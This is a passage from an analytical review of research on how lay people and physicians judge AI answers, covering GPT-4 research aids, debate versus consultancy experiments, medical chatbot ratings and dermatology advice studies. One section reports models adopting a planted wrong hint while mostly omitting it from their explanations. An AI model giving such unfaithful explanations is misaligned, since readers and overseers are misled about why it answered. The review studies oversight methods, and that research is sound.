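The participants in the first study could not consult outside sources. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Participants gave their initial probabilities, read an answer by GPT-4, and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving their final probabilities. GPT-4 answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly.

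Online research increased participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, although it should have helped them find the 12 errors. The same happened in a later group who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, so a lack of incentive does not seem to explain the increase.

The participants' notes suggest how this happened. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues quote several participants who had treated a lack of contradictory evidence as confirmation. One struggled to understand a legal question and sided with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". This is a sensible rule for someone who wants to get as many answers right as possible, but it's no use for finding the cases where the AI is wrong.

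Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Subject experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

A further ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among those who saw GPT-4's answers but received no list. We would expect a spread this narrow if people often deferred to GPT-4, because anyone who copied all its answers would have scored exactly 75%.

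Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to the group at random. Still, their results suggest that a determined researcher could find many of the answers online. They also show why groups with similar average scores can carry different risks. People who defer to the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them will confirm the model's errors rather than correct them, as it can when people research a question independently and make different mistakes.

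### Debate as help for judges

Debate is based on the benefit of seeing arguments for both options. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise models more capable than their judges. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. The method depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many of them, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always defers to the consultant is then right only 50% of the time, so deference can't raise accuracy as it can when a model is usually right.

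Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared the two methods using claims about COVID-19. They recorded the judges' opinions before and after each session, which separates errors the session caused from those the judges already held. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, 8.6% of debates changed a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges began with the right answer in just under two-thirds of sessions of either kind. Debate therefore misled about 13% of the judges who had started right, and consultancy about 36%. Consultancy also did more to increase the confidence of judges who were wrong both before and after.

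Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for several versions of the task and used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as debater and consultant. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. In one, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each person chose a statement, followed one debate or consultancy, and chose again.

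Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to that level. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues drew the statements from sources such as NASA but did not have subject experts verify them.

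In a debate, one side always defends the false statement, so a judge who gives the wrong verdict has accepted an error. 42% of the judges sided with the false statement even after reading a rebuttal of it. Confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to whether a verdict was right. Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with participants who later discussed the debate in groups, and among the most confident 28% of verdicts, a quarter were still wrong.

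The consultancy result is harder to interpret. The consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so a final accuracy of about 49% could mean that judges nearly always believed the consultant or that they were guessing. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of session would distinguish these explanations. Judges who always believed the consultant would score 100% when the consultant defended the true statement and 0% when the consultant defended the false one, while judges who guessed would score about 50% in both.

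A consultant that is wrong half the time is also unlike the models people use, which are usually right and so are trusted to some extent. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new methods with a model that argues for whichever answer it selects as correct. As of 2026, they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had done better than this. The experiment by Carro and colleagues was not such a test, because its consultant argued for the side it was assigned.

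## Written medical answers rated by the public and by physicians

Medical questions put to chatbots seldom have a known answer, unlike those in most of the sandwiching experiments, so researchers ask physicians to grade the answers and members of the public to rate the same ones. In the study that fits this method most closely, the public approved of almost all the answers, while physicians had doubts about nearly half of the AI's answers. The resulting estimate of hidden errors is very high, but it depends mostly on how the physicians graded.

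### Lay ratings of GPT-3's answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, collected 150 questions patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply. They had GPT-3, a long-outdated OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate.

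The study's preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the grading rules. A "yes" earned 3 points. A "maybe" earned 2 and meant that some of the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. A "no" earned 1 and meant that the answer included inaccurate information. The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as highly accurate, and the other 44% counted as having low accuracy.

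For the lay ratings, Shekar and colleagues chose 30 answers of each kind and 30 of the doctors' own replies. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
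| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

The difference between 95% and 87% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), but it is probably real, because a similar difference appeared when another 100 people rated the answers with a label naming the supposed source. Depending on the label, they called 95 to 96% of the accurate AI answers valid and 86 to 90% of the inaccurate ones. Lay raters seem to have been only slightly able to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

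In one published example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". The caution sounds responsible, and a reader who doesn't know what causes the condition has little reason to object.

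The raters only imagined being the patient. They had no symptoms to compare with the advice and no decision to make, unlike people who use AI advice to reach a diagnosis.

### Estimating the share of hidden errors

Shekar and colleagues do not report a persuasive-but-wrong share, but we can calculate one from their figures by treating "valid" as acceptance and "low accuracy" as wrong:

Persuasive-but-wrong share = 44% × 87% ≈ 38%

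Average gap = (44% × 87%) − (56% × 5%) ≈ 35.5 points

The cruder method would have given nearly the same result as the careful one here, because lay raters rejected only 5% of the accurate answers, which left little to cancel.

Both results depend far more on the physicians than on the lay raters, so estimates of this kind are only as accurate as the expert grading. If people accept about nine answers in ten, right or wrong, the share will be about nine-tenths of whatever the physicians reject. If the physicians had rejected 20% of the answers, the share would have been about 17%, and if they had rejected 60%, about 52%. The ratings that crowd workers gave Google's German translations were similarly uninformative, because nearly every system got a high score.

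### What counted as low accuracy

The cut-off at 10 points separates some answers in odd ways.

| Grades from the four physicians | Points | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Two yes, two maybe | 10 | High accuracy |
| Three yes, one no | 10 | High accuracy |
| One yes, three maybe | 9 | Low accuracy |
| Two yes, one maybe, one no | 9 | Low accuracy |
| Four maybe | 8 | Low accuracy |

An answer could count as having low accuracy even if no physician found anything inaccurate in it, for example if one physician called it accurate and the other three said that it depended on the situation. A lay rater who calls such an answer valid has not clearly missed an error. The second row shows the opposite problem, where an answer counts as highly accurate although one physician found inaccurate information in it. The preprint's written description limits the high category to answers without a single "no",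 but its scoring rule puts this combination there too.

Shekar and colleagues do not report how many answers had each combination of grades. Three of the four physicians gave the AI answers an average of 2.33 points, which is closer to "maybe" than to "yes", so answers with several maybes were probably common. If half of the low-accuracy answers contained nothing that any physician called inaccurate, and lay raters accepted both halves equally often, the persuasive-but-wrong share would fall from 38% to 19%.

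The two groups also answered different questions. The physicians judged whether *all* the information was accurate, while the lay raters judged whether the response was valid. If an answer contained a wrong detail that didn't affect the advice, a lay rater could reasonably call it valid, but a physician following the instructions would have to mark it down.

The estimate leaves out some problems because the physicians graded completeness separately from accuracy. An answer that recommended a suitable treatment but omitted a better one could still be rated highly accurate.

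### Graders who knew that AI had written the answers

The four physicians knew that they were grading an AI. To test whether this affected their grades, Shekar and colleagues asked three of them to also grade the doctors' replies, again knowing the source. Six other physicians from the same institutions graded both kinds of answer without being told the source. Each answer received three grades under each condition, which were added to give a score from 3 to 9.

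| | AI answers | Doctors' answers | Doctors' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source known | 7.00 | 8.12 | 1.12 |
| Source hidden | 8.11 | 8.24 | 0.13 |

When the physicians did not know the source of the answers, the doctors' lead almost vanished, and what remained was not statistically significant. The AI's scores rose by 1.11 points, compared with only 0.12 for the doctors'. Different people graded in the two conditions, but general leniency in the second group would have raised the doctors' scores too, so about one point of the rise is specific to the AI answers.

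The preprint does not report how many AI answers would have counted as inaccurate under blind grading, but the average and the standard deviation (0.96) set a limit. With three graders, an answer needed more than 6 points to count as highly accurate. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far below an average, the share at or below 6 is at most:

0.96² / (0.96² + (8.11 − 6)²) ≈ 17%

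If lay raters accepted 87% of those answers, the persuasive-but-wrong share would be at most 15%, down from the estimate of 38% for the same set of answers. Part of the drop comes from a more lenient cut-off, because one "yes" and two "maybes" from three graders were enough to pass. The 87% was also measured on answers that the first group had marked down, and lay raters might accept fewer of the answers that even blind graders found faulty.

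The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Physicians who know that an answer comes from an AI may mark it down unfairly, or they may read it more carefully and find real errors. Physicians who don't know may judge it more fairly, or the fluent writing may mislead them as it does everyone else. Scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but asking graders to name each error and having someone else check it would help.

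Hiding the source also works only if the writing doesn't reveal it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) removed revealing phrases from ChatGPT's answers and shuffled them with physicians' answers, but their three evaluators still recognized the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the two kinds of answer were similar in length, and lay people guessed the source correctly only about half the time. The researchers did not test whether the six physicians could do better.

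### One evaluator at each level of experience

The study by Krichevsky and colleagues is also a small test of whether more experienced physicians find more errors. Hospital staff, nearly all of them physicians, had sent 70 questions about medicines to a drug information centre in Hannover, Germany. Three physicians who co-wrote the paper compared the centre's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5, the free version in 2023, and noted whether each answer contained wrong information. The three had different levels of experience, and the paper calls them the beginner, the advanced evaluator and the expert.

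| Evaluator | Experience | Found wrong information in ChatGPT's answers | Found wrong information in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

Krichevsky and colleagues write that detection reflected expertise, since the expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more than the advanced evaluator. Each level had only one evaluator, so the differences may reflect temperament as much as knowledge. The share of answers the expert objected to was higher than the beginner's by 10 percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 points for the physicians. This could be because the expert graded more strictly, or because the expert knew more and both kinds of answer contained subtle errors. The evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted an omission as an error.

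The advanced evaluator accepted at least 16 of the 39 answers that the expert judged faulty, and the beginner accepted at least 7. These are minimums because the evaluators may have objected to different answers. They probably often did, since their agreement on this question was low (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.486). ChatGPT's error rate would have been 33% based on the advanced evaluator's verdicts alone and 56% based on the expert's alone.

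Some answers contained gross errors. One described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. A lay reader might well believe that, but the study had no lay raters, so it didn't measure how many of these errors the public would have accepted.

### How often physicians disagree about AI answers

Larger samples of physicians disagree too. HealthBench, a test of medical AI, grades answers on specific criteria, such as whether an answer seeks missing context or refers an emergency appropriately. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made on these criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

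Some agreement would occur by chance. The physicians judged that answers met the criteria 77% of the time, and two people who independently said yes at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The observed agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of slightly under 0.4. This is higher than the 0.25 between the two professional translators in the study by Toral and colleagues, but still far too low for a verdict on a single answer to be dependable.

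Most of the variation in verdicts (81.8%) was specific to the case. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% and the identity of the physician for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. On HealthBench, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself made no difference. Missing context may help explain the many "maybe" ratings in the study by Shekar and colleagues, whose physicians graded replies to short questions from strangers they could not examine or question. Still, it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement on HealthBench.

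Disagreement on this scale matters more as models improve. Suppose that every criterion has a right verdict and that each physician has a 13% chance of getting it wrong. Two physicians would then disagree about as often as HealthBench's graders did. If a model erred in 10% of its answers, one such physician would correctly reject 8.7% of all answers and wrongly reject 11.7%, so more than half of the rejected answers would be right. When lay raters accepted those right answers, the study would count them as hidden errors unless the researchers corrected for the graders' mistakes.

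### Inaccurate advice that lay people distrusted

Lay people don't approve of every answer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn, and fever in a child. Five of the replies were inaccurate. Inaccurate advice reduced trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, a much larger effect than any other factor in the analysis. Age, gender, experience with chatbots and confidence in understanding health information had no significant effect.

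The pooled results, calculated from the figures for each exchange, are as follows.

| | Thought the advice accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten accurate replies | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Five inaccurate replies | 23% | 19% | 58% |

The false acceptance rate is thus about 23%, compared with 87% in the study by Shekar and colleagues. Since a third of the replies were inaccurate, the persuasive-but-wrong share is 7.5%. The average gap is negative, as it was in the first example of 1,000 answers. If neutral ratings count as not accepting, participants accepted 57.7% of the replies, while a perfect judge would have accepted 66.7%, a gap of minus 9 points.

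Differences in the errors probably explain much of the contrast with the earlier study. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate replies on purpose, and some were easy to spot. Only 11% of participants believed a reply that told a heartburn sufferer to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous". But 36% believed that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration, an explanation a reasonable friend might give.

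The form of the question also affects the answers, because a seven-point scale lets doubtful people choose the middle, while a yes-or-no question about validity makes them pick a side. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate themselves, without having a clinician check. All participants saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have become more suspicious as they went along.

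### High ratings for clear and friendly writing

In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay raters rated the doctors' replies lowest. They called 81% of these replies valid, compared with 95% of the accurate AI answers, although physicians graded the doctors' replies highly whether or not they knew the source. This 14-point difference is larger than the 8-point difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, so something other than accuracy strongly influenced the lay ratings.

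Clarity is the most likely explanation. Raters said they understood the doctors' replies less well, and some of those replies were hasty. One about taping fingers for football gave useful warnings, including that rolled-up tape can cut off circulation, but was full of typing errors. Length can't be the reason here, because the replies did not differ significantly in word count. Their scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly either, but such formulas rely on syllable counts and sentence lengths and can miss muddled writing.

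Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of the writing from that of the supposed author. They took 65 patient questions from an online forum, each with a physician's reply and a chatbot's, and randomly told participants that either a physician or a chatbot had written the reply. The 1,454 participants included in the analysis read one reply each. These are their average ratings of trust, from 1 to 5:

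| | Told that a chatbot wrote it | Told that a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician's reply | 2.76 | 3.12 |

People rated a reply 0.36 points higher when they believed a physician had written it. They rated chatbot replies 0.82 points higher than physicians' replies, regardless of who they believed had written them. Ratings of quality and empathy followed the same pattern.

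Trained assistants who did not know the source then coded the replies. They found that the chatbot's replies were more reassuring, acknowledged the patient's feelings more and had a clearer structure. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies sounded, with physicians scoring 2.42 on a three-point scale and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot's replies also contained more medical information, so politeness alone doesn't explain their higher quality ratings. But nobody in the study graded the replies for accuracy, so a chatbot that was often wrong could have received the same ratings.

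Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and found that raters judged AI answers more empathetic than physicians' in five of six direct comparisons. The average advantage across four pooled studies was about one standard deviation, which is large, though the individual results varied widely. The AI answers also tended to be longer and contain more information.

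Lay readers and experts can also judge the same text differently because of its style. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) compared AI and human explanations against expert-derived standards of health communication, such as persuasive strategies and appeals to shared values. The AI's explanations scored lower, but lay readers consistently preferred them, apparently because they were clear, well structured and neutral in tone. The expert standards did not cover whether statements were true, so this gap reflects a disagreement about good writing and should not be counted as hidden errors.

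A pleasant style can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Those acceptances belong in the count, but they may be only a small part of it. If the inaccurate AI answers had been as hard to follow as the doctors' replies, and this had lowered their acceptance rate by the same 14 points, lay raters would still have accepted 73% of them.

### Comparisons with newer models

Few studies have had both physicians and lay people rate the same answers from recent models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025. Each model answered 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, and flagged invented facts.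 The lay people scored how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were.

The two groups rated different qualities, so subtracting one group's average from the other's would be meaningless. Afolabi and colleagues planned instead to correlate physicians' ratings with lay people's trust. This correlation doesn't measure hidden errors either, because it can be high even when lay people trust every answer too much, as long as they trust the worst ones a little less. The physicians' flags would be more useful, because researchers could count the answers that were flagged as containing an invented fact but still earned a high trust score.

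Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason not to rely on a model's explanation when judging its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a wrong hint to medical exam questions, and the models chose the hinted answer 74 to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. When an explanation omitted the hint, readers would have seen a medical argument for an answer that the model had largely taken from the hint.

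The published averages in two other studies are hard to interpret as evidence of hidden errors. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that experts gave physician-written answers 5.00 on each of three measures, while patients gave the same answers between 2.10 and 2.50. The experts' scores have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that 5 may have been a fixed baseline and not a rating. If the scores were real ratings, the large negative gap would mean that patients undervalued good answers.

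In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and licensed therapists rated AI answers above those written by therapists. Yet only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend such models to patients even for general information about mental health, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend them for advice like that given in therapy. Experts can prefer a model's answers and still distrust the model, so their ratings of individual answers don't capture all their concerns.

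Researchers can remove some of these differences before the rating starts. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), three cancer physicians graded answers that three AI models and medical social workers had written to 25 patients' questions. The researchers had the models write answers of about the same length as the social workers' and deleted phrases that identified the author as an AI. They also divided the answers into 648 paragraphs of advice, which the physicians scored one by one. If lay raters scored the same paragraphs, researchers could see which bad advice the raters had accepted, instead of inferring it from a rating of the whole answer.

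## Skin diagnosis: how wrong AI advice changes lay and medical decisions

Estimates of hidden errors in written medical answers depend heavily on how physicians grade those answers. Studies of skin diagnosis can avoid this problem by checking diagnoses against an image's label or a question's answer key, not against the judgment of the experts who take part. These studies also record decisions instead of ratings. Participants diagnose on their own, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Comparing the two decisions helps separate errors the AI caused from those people would have made anyway.

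### The experiment with lay people, physicians and students

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested lay people and physicians with four forms of AI advice. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The researchers chose images with well-established diagnoses, for example from a biopsy. An AI trained for this task had classified ten of the 12 correctly and two incorrectly.

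The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images, which showed a much wider range of skin diseases. A different AI had diagnosed nine or ten of the 12 correctly. Another 320 participants, all medical students, did the same task.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one form of advice. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation in plain language. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote these explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it the other AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for reasons supporting that diagnosis.

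### How lay decisions changed

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, for each form of advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

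The forms of advice that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The language-model explanation came out best overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

Overall change = (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ 7.7 points

On these figures, the explanation would raise average accuracy more than the diagnosis alone unless the AI was wrong on more than about 42% of images. As in the sandwiching experiments, deferring to a model that is usually right raises average accuracy, which hides the harm done when the model is wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, attributes lay participants' improvement to greater reliance on models that happened to be very good (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

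The 21.1-point fall in accuracy understates the false acceptance rate, because it leaves out people who had already chosen the wrong diagnosis before the AI agreed with them. To include them, we need lay people's unaided accuracy on the images that the AI got wrong, but Xu and colleagues' text gives only the overall figure, 69.7%. If unaided accuracy on those images was about the same, it fell to about 49% with the language-model explanation and 55% with the diagnosis alone. There were only two options, so everyone who ended up wrong agreed with the AI, and the false acceptance rates would be about 51% and 45%. More than half of these errors would have happened without any advice.

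Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

### What the explanation added

When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points even among people who saw only the diagnosis, without any argument for it. Some of them presumably trusted the AI more than themselves, and others may have changed their minds because they had a second chance to answer. The 21.1-point fall among people who read a language-model explanation also includes these effects, so neither fall alone measures how persuasive the explanation was.

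The 6.5-point difference between the two falls is a better measure of the explanation's effect. Random assignment made the groups similar except by chance, and both received diagnoses from the same AI, so the explanation is the only systematic difference between them. Jones and colleagues used the same approach to compare a conversation with a single line of advice. The 6.5 points still combine the effect of the reasons with the effect of fluent wording, because the explanation included both.

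This difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 6.2 points (*p* = 0.108), with a 95% confidence interval from 13.7 points worse to 1.3 points better than the diagnosis alone. The estimate is imprecise because each person saw only two wrong diagnoses. Also, half of the experimental groups saw the AI's advice before answering, so they had no unaided answer for comparison. If the groups were about equal in size, each fall in the table is based on about 80 people and 160 decisions.

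The evidence is stronger that the explanation made people follow the AI more closely in general. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, adding the explanation increased the gain from right advice by 4.8 points and the loss from wrong advice by 6.5 points. The combined difference of 11.3 points was statistically significant (*p* = 0.032). The preprint's main text supports its claim of a greater loss with a different result, an effect of 4.8 points (*p* = 0.035). That figure matches the extra gain from right advice, so the result may not concern the loss.

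Lay people also seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the language-model explanations, heat maps and similar images for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated language-model explanations still improved lay accuracy by about 9 points more than poorly rated similar images and about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps.

An explanation can mislead without inventing anything. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. Its explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a recognized warning sign of melanoma. This kind of mole can be irregular too, but a lay reader is unlikely to know that. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely included wrong or invented features, but they often relied on features that were unclear or only partly present.

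The setup may have made the explanations unusually persuasive. The researchers told GPT-4V to be brief and to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made its tone confident. They also told it to follow a standard melanoma checklist that participants had just learned in a tutorial, so the explanations justified each diagnosis with the only criteria many participants knew.

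### Why the physicians had little to lose

With AI advice, the physicians' first-choice accuracy rose from 11.5% to about 33%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any form of advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, compares expertise to a firewall.

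A floor effect could produce the same result, because even strong influence cannot lower accuracy much when it is already low. The physicians were wrong on nearly nine cases in ten before they saw any advice, so a wrong suggestion usually replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which does not change accuracy.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The accuracy figures cover the four diseases that the researchers studied most closely, for which the AI was right on eight of ten images. If accuracy did not change on the other two, the 21.5-point overall gain means a gain of about 27 points when the AI was right. Physicians had initially been wrong on about 88.5% of those images, so they switched to the AI's right diagnosis about 30% of the time (27 / 88.5). Suppose they gave up right diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones just as readily:

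Expected fall among physicians = 30% × 11.5% ≈ 3.5 points

Expected fall among lay people = 30% × 69.7% ≈ 21 points

By this calculation, physicians who could not tell good advice from bad would have seemed almost unaffected by the AI's errors. Lay people who were equally ready to switch would have lost as much accuracy as they did with the language-model explanation. The small change in physicians' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they could tell good advice from bad, though the calculation does not prove that they couldn't.

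It assumes that the physicians' unaided accuracy on the images the AI got wrong was also 11.5%. Xu and colleagues do not give the actual unaided accuracy on those images in their text, although it matters more than the overall average. If physicians had been right about 40% of those images and had kept nearly all of their right answers after seeing the AI's advice, we could conclude that they resisted bad advice. If they had been right about only 5%, they would have had few right answers to abandon.

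The physicians could also hedge by listing the AI's diagnosis second or third, and they often seem to have done so. With AI advice, the share of cases in which their three choices included the right diagnosis rose from 16.1% to about 60%, a much larger gain than for their first choice. Listing a wrong AI diagnosis second or third did not reduce their first-choice accuracy. Lay people had to choose one of two options, so they could not hedge this way.

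The study cannot rule out that explanations swayed physicians as much as lay people. When the AI was wrong, physicians who read a language-model explanation did 2.8 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better, which includes the 6.2-point loss estimated for lay people.

Dermatologists judging moles would make a better comparison group for the lay participants. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an average accuracy of 79.9% when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Experts this accurate give many right answers that wrong advice could change. If dermatologists and lay people judged the same moles, researchers could compare how many right answers each group abandoned after wrong advice.

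### Medical students on the same task

Xu and colleagues report that the medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether its advice was right or wrong. Both groups did the same task, so a difference in task difficulty cannot explain this difference.

To test this, they counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only on cases the AI also got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (*p* = 0.037). Greater self-reported knowledge of skin disease was associated with a further 7.3-point reduction (*p* = 0.005).

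These results are better evidence for the value of expertise than the comparison with lay people, but the definition of deference is too broad. It includes anyone who failed every case that the AI got wrong, even if they ignored the AI and didn't know the answers. Each participant had only two or three such cases. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each one would fail them all about 74% of the time without deferring to the AI, and a student with an 8.5% chance would do so about 80% of the time. A three-percentage-point difference in unaided accuracy could therefore produce nearly the whole difference in measured deference between physicians and students.

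Researchers could measure resistance to wrong AI advice separately from knowledge by counting only the cases in which a participant was right before seeing the advice, and reporting how often students and physicians kept their answers. However, few participants in this study would have had many such cases.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also randomly varied the order of the decisions. Some participants diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's advice. Others saw the advice immediately, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

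The order made little difference to final accuracy, which differed by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, neither significant. The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI's answer came first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and 19 points among physicians who read language-model explanations. But after adjustment, none of these differences was significant, and the one for physicians shrank to 12 points (*p* = 0.150).

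Columbia DBMI says clinicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. This is plausible, but the statistics do not establish it.

### Citations that seemed to support wrong answers

A more recent experiment tested experts, who knew enough that wrong advice could lead them to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. The questions came from existing sets with answer keys. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

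The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. To see how the physicians used the advice, Chanda and colleagues looked at the decisions where either CORA or the physician had been right, but not both.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
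| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when no citation seemed to support it, but abandoned most of their correct answers when a citation did. The groups are small, but the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (79 to 100% and 17 to 53%).

This does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Harder questions could also have made physicians less sure of their own answers and more likely to misread a passage. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the citations experimentally, and they propose pairing right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages that only share the topic, contradictory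 passages or no passages. Random assignment to these versions would isolate the effect of citations, as it did for explanations in the study by Xu and colleagues.

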